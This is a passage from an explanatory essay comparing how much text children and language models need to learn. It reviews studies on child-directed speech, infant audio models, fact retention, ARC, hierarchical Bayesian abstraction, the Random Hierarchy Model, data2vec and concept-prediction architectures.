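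Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, found a similar division with even less text. They used transcripts of conversations in 20 English-speaking families, taken from videos that recorded everyday life from a young child's viewpoint. They trained small models on each family separately and on all the families together. Three of their tests asked the model to choose between two sentences, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One tested grammar, another basic knowledge of the physical and social world. The third tested property inheritance: after reading that a "wug" is a bird, for example, a model should find it more likely that a wug has feathers. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

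| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Property inheritance | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Largest single family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

Grammar improved by about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in text, while the other two scores barely changed. Three other models showed the same pattern. The failure on property inheritance is the most interesting, because the task requires a model to apply what it knows about a category to a new member. A model that does this needs to learn that birds have feathers only once, rather than separately for each kind of bird.

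A child's share of text might still be enough to teach such things. At Frank's higher rate, 2.8 million words is less than three months of speech. When Feng and colleagues trained the same models on between 10 and 200 million tokens of simple dialogue between children and adults, written by GPT-4, all four of their test scores (the fourth concerned similarity between words) rose steadily with each doubling of the training data. But GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any child hears, and its dialogues may have more varied content than real families provide. Transcripts of real speech to children are too scarce for a proper comparison, since the main public archive has only about 29 million words in English.

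Models trained on text from some families were noticeably better than models trained on a similar amount from others. The features that best predicted a model's scores included how varied the grammatical patterns were and how much the child spoke. Word count alone is therefore an incomplete measure of what a learner has received.

### Learning from the first thousand days of sound

A transcript already divides speech into words, which a child must learn to do. In *The Richness of Experience* (2026), Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues at Princeton University describe models trained without that help, on recordings from the homes of eight infants. Cameras and microphones ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, for a median of 960 days, and captured between 6 and 27 million words near each child. The journal *Science* published the study in November 2026, according to Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть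 обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, on the Russian science site N + 1.

The researchers trained a separate model for each child, starting from random weights and using audio from that child's days in order. One part of the model learned to sort 20-millisecond units of sound into 512 kinds. Another part learned to predict the next unit. Every week, the researchers tested each model on speech from the following week.

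On average, the models learned to distinguish 37.5 of the 39 English phonemes, the sounds that tell one word from another, within about 12 to 15 months of simulated time. They then learned thousands of words. On a standard list of 649 early words, their progress differed from the children's by an average of 22 days. The amount of speech mattered a great deal. One model, for a child the researchers call Coral, learned none of the listed words from 10 per cent of each day's speech and 80 of them from 30 per cent. From 70 per cent, it learned about 90 per cent as many as it did from all of the speech.

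This is good evidence that a model can learn to find sounds and words through prediction, from roughly as much speech as a child hears. The match with the children is less impressive. Some of it comes from fitting, because Raviv and colleagues adjusted three settings, including how fast the model learns, separately for each child. The tests for knowing a word also differed. A child counted as knowing a word if a parent reported that the child understood it, whereas the model only had to predict the word's sounds correctly at least 15 times, which it could do for "dog" without knowing what a dog is. The model's training speech was also generated by a computer from the transcripts, with no background noise, and the researchers didn't test grammar or reasoning.

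Coral's home supplied about 10 million words a year, but the model did well only when each day included about 25 to 30 rounds of speech, most of it replayed from earlier days. It therefore processed the equivalent of 250 to 300 million words a year. The researchers compare this to how the brain seems to replay memories during sleep. By the usual definition, replay adds no new data, so it improves sample efficiency but takes more computation. If children learn in a similar way, counting the words they hear understates how much practice they get.

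### Adding one fact or skill

Adults often remember something they have heard once, though they also forget a lot. Models usually need more repetition to store a fact in their weights. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented subjects into the training of OLMo, an open model. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it assigned to the passage's facts rose, but the gain faded as training continued on other text. The researchers suggest that a fact has to appear again before the previous gain disappears if the model is to retain it, which would explain why models remember rare facts poorly.

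Language models can need many repetitions to learn facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models similar to GPT-2 on invented biographies. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits of knowledge per weight. Those trained on each fact 100 times stored about one, which left about half of their capacity unused.

How well models learn facts from ordinary text also depends on frequency. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000. Facts that appear in many documents may also be easier for other reasons,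 but when the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, it did worse on the questions those documents covered.

The number of times a model must see a fact to learn it depends on the model's size, the spacing of the repetitions and how well the fact fits with what the model has already learned. All three studies used models that are now old. They still show that even a model with a good category of "composer" may need to see who wrote a particular song many times before it can recall the answer, whereas a person with the same category usually needs fewer repetitions.

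There is less evidence about skills. Patel's complaint about expert examples is plausible. So is his point that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method makes a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. But neither measures how much practice a model needs. Companies that can afford more examples will keep buying them as long as the product improves, even if a tenth as many would have produced a competent beginner.

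### New rules from a few examples

Models can need much less text when the information is in their prompt. A model that has read the instructions for an unfamiliar programming tool can often use the tool straight away. ARC is the best-known test of rules harder than very simple ones such as ABA.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can always buy more skill with more training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. In simplified form, his definition is

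intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience)

Tasks are harder for a system when they are less like those it has encountered before. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less built-in knowledge (priors) and less practice.

Each ARC puzzle typically shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might move every red shape down until it touches something. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to need only general knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count.

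On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May of that year, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games without instructions. A system has to discover the goal by trying things, and it loses points for taking more actions than people do. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, using the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test).

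These results are strong evidence that language models can infer an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles gave GPT-5.6 Sol no more examples than they gave o3, so the newer model does much more with the same information.

But the scores measure only skill, the top line of Chollet's formula for intelligence. They leave out experience, which is in the bottom line, so they don't measure efficiency in training or intelligence as he defines it. A model that solved 92.5 per cent of the puzzles after 100 million words of training would get the same score as one that needed 100 trillion. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice on similar puzzles. Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of others that use related rules. Patel thinks that recent progress in general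 has come mostly from developers widening the range of their training data, rather than from making models learn more from each example.

Under both interpretations, the trained model can form abstractions from its prompt. The interpretations differ on how much training this ability took and how far it extends beyond familiar kinds of puzzles. A test of efficiency would have to keep the training data constant as well as the puzzles, as BabyLM does for grammar.

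### Comparing a trained model with an adult

Some researchers think most comparisons between people and models are unfair because the models start with random weights and the people don't. An adult who quickly learns a board game already knows about turns, rules, winning and other people's intentions. On this view, we should compare the adult with a model that has finished its main training, and such a model also learns quickly from its prompt.

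People depend heavily on what they already know. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues changed the appearance of a simple game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like what they were. The underlying game was the same, but hiding the main visual clues together raised the average time people took to finish it from under two minutes to more than twenty. A computer program learning the game from scratch would not have benefited from those clues.

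The objection is right about many popular comparisons. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, as Patel says, but only after some 16 years of learning how objects and people move. The objection is also a good reason to compare adults with trained models on tests such as ARC. But if the main training is the model's equivalent of growing up, the model still needs at least tens of thousands of times as many words as a person does. Evolution, the senses and the size of the brain may explain part of that difference, but they don't make the model's use of text more efficient.

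A person who works out a rule from three examples can usually still use it the next day. A model that works out the same rule from examples in its prompt loses it when the prompt is gone, unless someone saves the examples and supplies them again. Storing the rule in the model's weights takes further training, which requires repetition. An adult often learns something quickly and remembers it in one step, while current models mostly do the two by separate methods that need very different amounts of data.

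## Why abstraction should reduce the text needed

An adult who works out a new rule from three examples already has a good idea of what such rules look like. That general knowledge must itself be either learned or innate. If learning it took more experience than learning each rule separately, abstraction would not reduce the total experience needed. Cognitive scientists have shown that an idealised learner can acquire general knowledge from surprisingly little experience. More recent work calculates how much abstraction reduces the data needed to learn an artificial language that neural networks can learn.

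### Learning the general before the particular

A hierarchical Bayesian model is a learner that holds probabilities for hypotheses at several levels. For example, it might have hypotheses about one family's eating habits and about how much families differ in general. Each new observation changes the probabilities at every level. Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, point out that such learners often settle the general question before the particular ones, an effect they call the blessing of abstraction.

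Their simulated learner observed 50 small systems, each with four variables. For each system, it had to work out which variables affected which, out of 543 possible arrangements. It also had to find the general laws that all 50 systems obeyed, out of 691 possible sets of laws. An example of a law is that certain variables have no causes inside the system. In most runs, the learner found the right set of laws from fewer than 30 observations per system, often before it had worked out the systems themselves. It soon learned new arrangements almost as efficiently as a learner that had the correct laws from the start.

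The general question is easier because all the evidence is relevant to it. Thirty observations may be too few to determine how one system works, but all 50 systems obey the same laws, so the learner has up to 1,500 observations for learning the laws.

The researchers' program checked every possibility, so the simulation shows how much a learner could infer from the data with an exhaustive search. A brain or a neural network has to search with less computation and might miss the general laws. The program's task was also easier because one visible feature perfectly identified the variables that had no causes.

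### Bags of marbles

The saving is easiest to calculate in an example from philosophy that appears in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007). A learner draws black and white marbles from many bags. The learner then draws only one marble from a new bag and wants to know what share of the marbles in that bag are black.

Two numbers describe the bags in general. The average share of black marbles across all bags is β. The other number, α, describes how mixed the bags are. When α is close to 0, nearly every bag contains a single colour, and when α is large, every bag has roughly the average mixture. After drawing n marbles from a new bag, k of them black, a learner who knows α and β should expect the share of black marbles to be

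expected share = (k + αβ) / (n + α)

General knowledge therefore has the same effect as having already drawn α marbles from the new bag, a share β of them black. The table shows what the learner should expect after drawing one black marble.

| Earlier experience | α | β | Expected share of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or none that the learner can use | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 20 bags, half all black and half all white | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
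| 20 mixed bags, a quarter of the marbles black | 14 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The values of α in the last two rows are illustrative. Kemp and colleagues average over many values of α, but their reported results are also 0.75 and 0.99. After seeing 20 bags that each held marbles of a single colour, their model learned almost as much from one marble in a new bag as it had from 20 marbles in an old one. A learner that learned about each bag separately would need many more marbles from the new bag to become as confident.

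The spread of the earlier marbles across bags matters as much as their number. Kemp and colleagues gave the model 64 marbles from single-coloured bags. When 32 came from each of two bags, it learned a lot about those two bags but little about bags in general. It learned most about bags in general when it saw two marbles from each of 32 bags. When it saw one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about whether bags are mixed, because that takes at least two marbles from the same bag. Li and Webb's networks also learned an abstract rule more readily from varied examples than from repetitive ones, although the reason may be different for a network.

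The model can also infer the general fact with more confidence than any particular one. Given two marbles from each of 32 bags, with 22 of the pairs mixed, it assigned a fairly high probability to bags usually being mixed, but its estimates of any single bag's contents remained uncertain.

Children seem to benefit in a similar way. In an experiment that Kemp and colleagues describe, researchers taught 17-month-olds names for four invented kinds of object, using two examples of each. The examples of a kind had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. After eight weeks of training, the children heard a new name for a new object and chose which of three other objects shared that name. They chose the one with the same shape 70 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent in a repeat of the experiment. Children don't normally match objects by shape in this way until they are older. The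 training also increased the number of object names they used in everyday life. Kemp and colleagues' model also learned to match objects by shape when trained on the same eight objects.

The children learned less when the researchers left out the names. They still matched familiar objects by shape but did not extend the pattern to new kinds. The model should have learned equally well without names, as long as it knew which objects belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have realised which ones did. If so, the experiment points to the learner's need for this information. The marble example takes it for granted, since the learner can see which marbles came from the same bag. Ordinary text doesn't label which words belong together, so a language model has to discover that "dog" and "idea" are both nouns while it is learning what nouns do.

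### An artificial language with hidden levels

Korchinski and colleagues' 2026 paper calculates how much data this discovery takes in the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial language with a simple but deep structure. Four numbers define it:

- v, the number of different symbols at each level
- s, the number of symbols that each symbol expands into
- m, the number of different ways in which a symbol can expand
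- L, the number of rounds of expansion, or depth

A small example has v = 2, s = 3, m = 2 and L = 2:

```
A → a a b   or   a b a        a → 0 0 0   or   1 0 1
B → b a b   or   b b a        b → 0 1 1   or   1 1 0
```

A program writes a string by picking A or B at random, expanding it with one of that letter's two rules, and then expanding each of the resulting letters. For example, A might become "a a b" and then "000 101 110". The learner sees only the nine digits, so the letters are latent variables.

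If the program had written "101" instead of the opening "000", the string would still be grammatical and the letters above it would be the same. Korchinski and colleagues call "000" and "101" synonyms because they have the same parent, a. Grouping them is an abstraction, because only their parent matters for the rest of the string.

The rules are random, except that every symbol has exactly m expansions and no two symbols share one. Each group of s symbols therefore has at most one possible parent. Of the vˢ possible groups at a level, only vm are grammatical. Some groups must be ungrammatical for the language to be learnable from strings alone, because if every group were allowed, every string would be equally likely and there would be no patterns to find.

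For a larger example, take v = m = 8, s = 3 and L = 5. Each string has 3⁵ = 243 tokens, and 64 of the 512 possible triples are grammatical at each level. The grammar has only 320 rules but generates about 10¹¹⁰ different strings. No learner could succeed by memorizing strings, but one that found the rules would know the whole language.

### Finding the synonyms

Synonyms are interchangeable, so the symbols around them have the same probabilities. In the small language, the digits near "000" follow the same pattern as those near "101", because both depend only on the parent, which is *a* in each case. A learner can therefore group triples by what tends to appear near them.

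To do this, it picks a position in a neighbouring triple with the same grandparent but a different parent. For each triple, it records how often each of the v symbols appears at that position. These frequencies form the triple's context vector. Synonyms have identical context vectors, apart from sampling noise.

The learner needs enough strings for the differences between parents to stand out from this noise. With P strings, it sees each of the vm triples about P/(vm) times at a given position. An average over N observations is typically off by about 1/√N, so the noise is about √(vm/P). In a typical random grammar, the true context vectors of different parents differ by about 1/m. The learner can separate them once

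√(vm/P) < 1/m, which means P > vm³

In the larger example, vm³ is 4,096. In 4,096 strings, each triple appears about 64 times at a given position, which reduces the noise to 1/8, the same size as the difference between parents.

Counting rules gives the same answer. The connection between a triple and a symbol in the neighbouring triple passes through three rules: one that produced the triple from its parent, one that produced both parents from the grandparent, and one that produced the neighbouring triple. For each rule, the program chose at random among m options that the learner can't see. Each unseen choice weakens the connection and multiplies the number of strings needed by m.

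### Predicting tokens or predicting latents

After finding the synonyms, the learner can replace each triple with a label for its parent. The 243 tokens become 81 labels, and the learner can then look for synonyms among triples of these labels. The amount of text needed now depends on what the learner is trying to predict.

Suppose the model still predicts tokens. It can use the labels to describe the context, but its target remains at the bottom of the neighbouring branch, one rule further away than before. Each new level adds another rule, and each added rule multiplies the number of strings the model needs by m. Token prediction therefore needs about vm^(ℓ+2) strings to recover the symbols at hidden level ℓ.

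In latent prediction, the learner instead predicts its own label for a neighbouring symbol. Both ends of the connection are one level higher, so it still passes through only three rules. Each level is therefore as easy to learn as the first.

| Hidden level | Symbols in each string | Strings needed to predict tokens | Strings needed to predict latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
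| 2 | 27 | 32,768 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 9 | 262,144 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 3 | 2,097,152 | 4,096 |

The numbers in a column should not be added together, because the learner can use the same strings for every level. Token prediction therefore needs about vm^(L+1) strings to recover all four levels, or 2.1 million, while latent prediction needs about vm³, or 4,096. They differ by a factor of m^(L−2), which is 512 here. In tokens, the totals are about 510 million and 1 million, respectively. Neither method can recover the top symbol, because there is nothing outside it for the learner to compare.

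These figures leave out constants and logarithms. Korchinski and colleagues prove that a step-by-step clustering method recovers the hidden levels, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

P ≥ C × [vm + vm³/(1 − f)] × log(Lvm/δ)

Here f is the share of possible triples that are grammatical, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. If we allow a 5 per cent chance of failure, the logarithm is about 9 in the example, so 4,096 is a guide to the scale and could easily be too low by a factor of ten or more. The depth L appears only inside the logarithm, so adding levels requires very little extra text.

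The figure for token prediction is less well supported, because it comes from counting unseen choices and from experiments, not from a proof that follows a network through its training. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) gave a higher estimate of vm^(2L−1), or about 1.1 billion strings in the example. That calculation requires the data to reveal connections between tokens at both ends, while the newer one assumes that the network can use the levels it has already recovered to describe the context. The 2026 paper's test on a language with four levels fits the lower estimate, though it used only one training run for each setting.

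Experiments also support the estimate for latent prediction. Korchinski and colleagues tested the clustering method with the same v, s and L as in the larger example and varied m. The data it needed grew as m to the power 3.1 ± 0.3. They then built a neural network from a stack of small modules that predict and group symbols, and found a power of about 2.9. Increasing the depth of the language from three to seven levels didn't change how many strings this network needed. The network still worked when each module learned only from its own errors, which is closer to how many neuroscientists think the brain learns, though the experiments can't show whether the brain does anything like this.

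### What token predictors recover

In this artificial language, a network can form abstractions without latent prediction. Cagnetta and Wyart trained networks to predict the last token of each string and varied the size of the training set. They then replaced parts of a string with synonyms to see whether the activations changed. With little training data, the networks responded to the exact tokens. With more data, some activations stopped responding to synonym swaps at the lowest level, and then at higher levels. These activations represented the hidden symbol rather than the particular tokens it generated. In a separate test with transformers, the loss fell in steps, as the calculation predicted.

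In this theory, next-token prediction produces reusable abstractions, starting from the lowest level, but it is an inefficient way to learn the higher ones because each level takes m times as many strings as the one below it. Korchinski and colleagues expect the two methods to differ most when data are scarce and to reach the same representations if the training set is large enough. Examining a fully trained model would therefore not reveal how much data either method needed to learn them.

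In the marble example, the learner could acquire general knowledge first, but in the artificial language the order is reversed. A fact about bags in general applies to every bag, so evidence from each of them helps. A high-level symbol is general in a different sense. It stands for a longer stretch of the string, so the learner has to recognise its parts first. Both arguments still depend on combining evidence from different cases. In the larger example, a block of nine tokens can take 32,768 grammatical forms. Once the learner has labelled the lowest level, these become 64 triples, each with 512 times as many observations behind it.

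Latent prediction doesn't reduce the text needed to learn the lowest level of the artificial language. If word classes such as "noun" correspond to a low level, we shouldn't expect it to make them much easier to learn. It would reduce the text needed for longer structures, perhaps for how sentences form an argument or a story. This may be related to the finding that models need much less text to learn grammar than common-sense knowledge, but nobody has matched these kinds of knowledge to levels of the artificial language, and common sense may be harder to learn for other reasons.

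One part of the theory does hold for real text. In Shakespeare's plays, Cagnetta and Wyart found that the statistical connection between two characters weakens with distance, roughly in proportion to the distance raised to the power −1.4. A small training set therefore reveals only short-range connections, and detecting connections at twice the distance takes about seven times as much text. They also trained transformers on different numbers of preceding characters. The models given fewer characters stopped improving at smaller training sets, in line with this calculation. Wikipedia articles gave similar results. This supports the idea that distant connections take more data to learn, but any text whose connections weaken in the same way would give the same result, whether or not it had hidden levels.

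### data2vec and the case for stacking

The clustering method and the stack of modules both work through the hidden levels explicitly. Korchinski and colleagues also tested data2vec, a 2022 training method for speech, images and text, which has no explicit levels.

data2vec uses two copies of a network, called the student and the teacher. The student receives an input with some tokens hidden, and the teacher receives the complete input. At each hidden position, the student has to predict the teacher's activations, averaged over its last few layers, instead of the missing token. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so the target changes as the student learns.

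The researchers trained data2vec on languages with four levels and 16 symbols, in which symbols expand into pairs. The number of strings it needed grew as m^2.8, close to the predicted m^3. When they trained the same transformer to fill in missing tokens, the number grew roughly as m^5, as the formula for token prediction implies. The comparison shows how quickly the amount of data needed grows, but not how much less data2vec needs for a particular language. Every training step in these runs used new strings, so a method that only took more steps to train would also appear to need more data.

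The researchers think data2vec learns successively higher levels without being instructed to. At first, the teacher's activations contain little beyond the tokens, so the student learns the lowest hidden level, as any token predictor would. As the teacher's weights catch up with the student's, the teacher's activations come to include these hidden symbols, and predicting them leads the student to the next level. Two checks support this explanation. Linear probes could read the hidden symbols from the teacher's activations once the training set reached the predicted size, and swapping synonyms changed the student's activations less than swapping in unrelated text did. The explanation still assumes that training picks up any pattern as soon as it stands out from the noise, which the researchers have not proved for networks of this kind.

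This bears on a proposal by the AI researcher Yann LeCun to stack networks that predict their own representations, so that each one works at a coarser scale than the one below. He calls these networks joint-embedding predictive architectures. If a single data2vec network already finds every level, an explicit stack may add little. Korchinski and colleagues note that the stacked versions tried so far have brought moderate improvements at best. But they also mention two designs from 2026, Bootleg and V-JEPA 2.1, that set separate prediction targets at several layers, with reported state-of-the-art results. The theory doesn't cover those designs, so it weakens the case for stacking but doesn't settle whether stacking helps.

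data2vec also produces representations, not text. It has no probabilities for the next token and couldn't replace a language model by itself. The researchers suggest combining latent prediction with token prediction, and comparing the two on real language with the same network and a range of training set sizes.

### Where natural language differs

The formulas for the artificial language are simple because they rest on assumptions that don't hold for English. Every string has the same tree of nested triples, and the clustering method is given the position where each triple begins. English phrases vary in length, and a learner has to find their boundaries. For example, the two-word phrase "the dog" and the eight-word phrase "the dog that my sister found last winter" can fill the same place in a sentence.

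Each triple in the artificial language also has only one possible parent. In the English sentence "I saw her duck", the last two words could refer to her bird or to her lowering her head. The context vector for "her duck" would mix the two uses, and a method that puts each phrase into exactly one group would have no suitable group for it. Even words with a single meaning are rarely perfect synonyms. "Big" and "large" are interchangeable before "house" but not before "sister", so in English, whether one word can replace another depends on the context.

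The proof also requires the context vectors of different hidden symbols to differ by about 1/m. Korchinski and colleagues expect this in random grammars, but they support it partly with an informal argument. Two categories in a natural language may be much closer. For example, nouns for towns and nouns for villages appear in very similar contexts, so a learner might need an enormous amount of text to separate them by this method.

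English also differs from the artificial language in a way that could favour token predictors. Each level of the artificial language has its own symbols and rules, so learning the lowest level doesn't help a model learn the rules of the highest. English uses the same rules at different levels. For example, the noun phrase "the owner of the dog" contains another noun phrase, "the dog", and can itself be part of a longer one. A token predictor that learned the rule from short phrases might apply it to long ones and need less of the extra text. The theory does not yet cover rules that can apply to their own output.

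The calculations also assume that a symbol's expansions are about equally common, whereas a few words and constructions make up a large share of English text. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) relaxed this assumption at one level of the language. They gave the k-th most common expansion a probability proportional to 1/k^(1+a), so the common expansions become more dominant as a increases.

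When networks learned from labels to identify the symbol at the top of the tree, uneven rules made errors fall gradually, as the networks learned rarer and rarer expansions, instead of dropping sharply at one training set size. For next-token prediction, uneven rules changed the details of the learning curve but not how quickly the loss fell over the long run, which still depended on the hierarchy. The estimate for token predictors may therefore still hold without the assumption of even rules.

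The effect on latent prediction is less clear, because the 2026 proof assumes that all grammatical triples are about equally common. With a = 1 and eight expansions, the most common would occur 65 per cent of the time and the rarest 1 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent each if all were equally common. A learner would need about twelve times as many strings to see the rarest expansion as often as in the equal case. It could still group the common expansions early, and perhaps use them to make progress at the next level, but the published theorem doesn't establish how well this would work.

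Even if all these problems were minor, we would not know how much of the human advantage the theory explains. The ratio m^(L−2) is extremely sensitive to m and L. It is 8 when m = 2 and L = 5, and 64 million when m = 20 and L = 8. The measured gap between people and models, roughly a factor of 100,000, falls between those values, but Korchinski and colleagues do not estimate m or L for English. Choosing values to match the gap would not provide evidence for the theory.

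The artificial language also has no particular facts to learn, only its 320 rules, and the strings provide repeated evidence about each rule. Ordinary text contains many particular facts, such as who wrote a song, that grouping cannot supply.

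## Training models to predict or practise abstractions

Latent prediction needs far less data than token prediction in an artificial language, but ordinary text lacks that language's tidy structure. Researchers have tried several ways to build abstraction into training on ordinary text. They have changed what the model predicts, given it abstract exercises before training it on any text, chosen its starting weights, or designed the network so that it has to treat different inputs alike.

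Only some of these experiments measure how much text a method saves. A new model that reaches an ordinary model's final loss after training on half as many tokens has saved half the text, at least for that level of loss. If both models train on the same text and the new one scores two points higher on a test, it is the better model, but we can't tell how much text the method saves. The comparison also depends on the size of the ordinary model. Larger models usually reach a given loss from fewer tokens, so a method that adds weights to a model may appear to save text only because it makes the model larger.

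### Predicting whole sentences

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues at Meta, 2024) moves furthest from next-token prediction by treating each sentence as one concept. An existing encoder, SONAR, turns each sentence into a vector, the model predicts the next sentence's vector, and a decoder turns the prediction back into words. SONAR covers up to 200 languages and is designed to represent meaning independently of language, so the model can write in languages it was not trained on.

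Predicting the next sentence's vector is difficult because a sentence can have many good continuations. After "She opened the letter", a story might continue with good or bad news. A model that minimises the squared distance to the true vector does best by predicting an average of the likely vectors, which may not match any sensible sentence. The researchers therefore also tried diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one particular vector.

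Barrault and colleagues first trained models with 1.6 billion weights on about 1.3 trillion tokens, then one with 7 billion weights on about 2.7 trillion. (The abstract on Meta's website gives the last figure as 7.7 trillion.) They report that the larger model generalised to many languages better than existing models of its size. It was compared with Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in tests of summarising and expanding text, according to InfoQ (2025). Those models had trained on different text, so we can't tell from the comparison whether predicting sentences lets a model learn from less data. At 1.6 billion weights, an ordinary language model did better than the concept models in one of the main comparisons.

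The sentence vectors also came from a pretrained encoder, and the token counts don't include the text it was trained on.

In *SONAR-LLM*, Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) kept the sentence vectors but returned to the usual loss. Their model predicts a vector, SONAR's decoder converts it into token probabilities, and training scores those probabilities against the actual words. They describe the output quality of models with 39 million to 1.3 billion weights as competitive, but that claim doesn't cover how much data the models need.

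### Predicting concepts alongside tokens

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes ConceptLM, which keeps next-token prediction and adds a second task, predicting the next concept. The model averages the vectors of each group of four tokens to form a concept. It then divides this averaged vector into segments and learns a list of 64 typical values for each segment. The smallest version based on GPT-2 has 12 segments, which allows 64¹², or about 5 × 10²¹, combinations.

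From the earlier concepts, the model predicts the next one as a weighted mixture of the listed values, then adds its prediction to the activations that it uses to predict tokens. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

total loss = token loss + average of ‖ĉ − c‖² + list loss

Here c is the actual next concept and ĉ is the predicted one. The last term keeps the lists close to the vectors that occur in practice.

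These concepts are much cruder than the name suggests. Every group has four tokens, regardless of where phrases begin and end. The versions based on GPT-2 average each group before the first layer, so no layer has yet combined the words. This averaging is an abstraction in the mathematical sense, but it discards the order of the words within a group. If each word is one token, "dog bites man again" and "man bites dog again" have exactly the same average.

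The researchers trained GPT-2 models of four sizes on 8 billion tokens. The table gives their perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Size of ordinary model | Ordinary | Ordinary with two extra layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 22.04 | 21.22 | 20.68 | 20.56 |
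| 355 million | 17.97 | 17.67 | 17.03 | 16.81 |
| 774 million | 16.01 | 15.89 | 15.41 | 15.20 |
| 1.5 billion | 14.99 | 14.94 | 14.60 | 14.40 |

The ordinary models with two extra layers have about as many weights as ConceptLM. ContextLM, an earlier design that also processes groups of tokens but does not predict explicit concepts, achieved between 63 and 82 per cent of ConceptLM's improvement over those models. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving the network a coarser view of the text, and less from predicting concepts. In a longer run on 300 billion tokens, with a model of 410 million weights, ContextLM did very slightly better than ConceptLM on held-out text (8.67 against 8.70, where lower is better).

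ConceptLM matched the largest ordinary GPT-2 model after training on 76 per cent of the tokens. The ordinary model lacked the two extra layers, but they hardly helped at this size, so the comparison is reasonably fair. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained further after its main training, adding concept prediction raised its average score on four tests by 0.4 points compared with the same further training without it.

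### A saving at 5.73 trillion tokens

A team at Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University then tried the method on a far larger scale, training a model with 8.9 billion weights on 5.73 trillion tokens (*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, 2026). The model forms its concepts after 16 layers of ordinary processing, so they can reflect context. The team also prevented the concept loss from changing its own targets, because the network could otherwise have lowered that loss by making all concepts alike.

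The comparison model was OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on the same text. The concept model reached OLMo's final loss after 51.3 per cent of the tokens, or about 2.9 trillion. No other method covered here has shown a saving in text at such a large scale, but the comparison has serious weaknesses.

The first is size, since the concept model has about as many weights as a 40-layer version of OLMo, which normally has 32 layers. To check how much this mattered, the team trained ordinary models with 34 and 40 layers on 200 billion tokens. The concept model clearly beat the 34-layer model, which uses about the same amount of computation, but only approached the loss of the 40-layer model. Compared with the 40-layer model, it used about 15 per cent less computation but just as much text. The gap between the concept model and the standard OLMo widened during the full run, so a longer test against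 the 40-layer model might have turned out differently.

The concept model also had extra connections that let later layers use the outputs of many earlier ones. In a smaller concept model, with about a billion weights, these connections alone reduced the loss by 0.032. A test at about 3 billion weights better shows what the concepts add, because the ordinary model had the same kind of connections and used about the same computation. The concept model's loss averaged 0.0098 lower over 150 billion tokens. In the full run, the final gap with OLMo was 0.091. These figures come from different models and stages of training, but they suggest that predicting concepts accounts for only part of the reported saving. Differences in the training recipe may account for more of it, because the team compared its model with an OLMo model that other researchers had trained and released.

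Even so, concept prediction was a better use of computation than training the model to predict the token two places ahead as well as the next one. Adding that second prediction lowered the ordinary 3-billion-weight model's average loss by 0.0065 and took about 16 per cent more computation.

The lower loss brought mixed gains in ability. After the main training, the concept model beat OLMo by an average of 2.45 points across a wide range of tests, and scored 45 per cent on school mathematics problems compared with OLMo's 39. After a second stage of training on 100 billion selected tokens, its average lead fell to 0.59 points, and it was slightly worse than OLMo at writing code.

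After the main training, the model answered 40 per cent of the questions on one trivia test correctly, compared with OLMo's 48 per cent, but it did better than OLMo on another. The team then trained only the 17 million weights that define and predict concepts. This raised the trivia score by 9 points, about half the gain from training every weight. In mathematics, it produced about 70 per cent of the gain from training every weight. The developers point out that feed-forward blocks, which this method leaves unchanged, store much of a transformer's factual knowledge. Better concepts plausibly help less with facts than with skills, but one adaptation experiment is weak evidence for that.

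### Borrowing concepts from a smaller model

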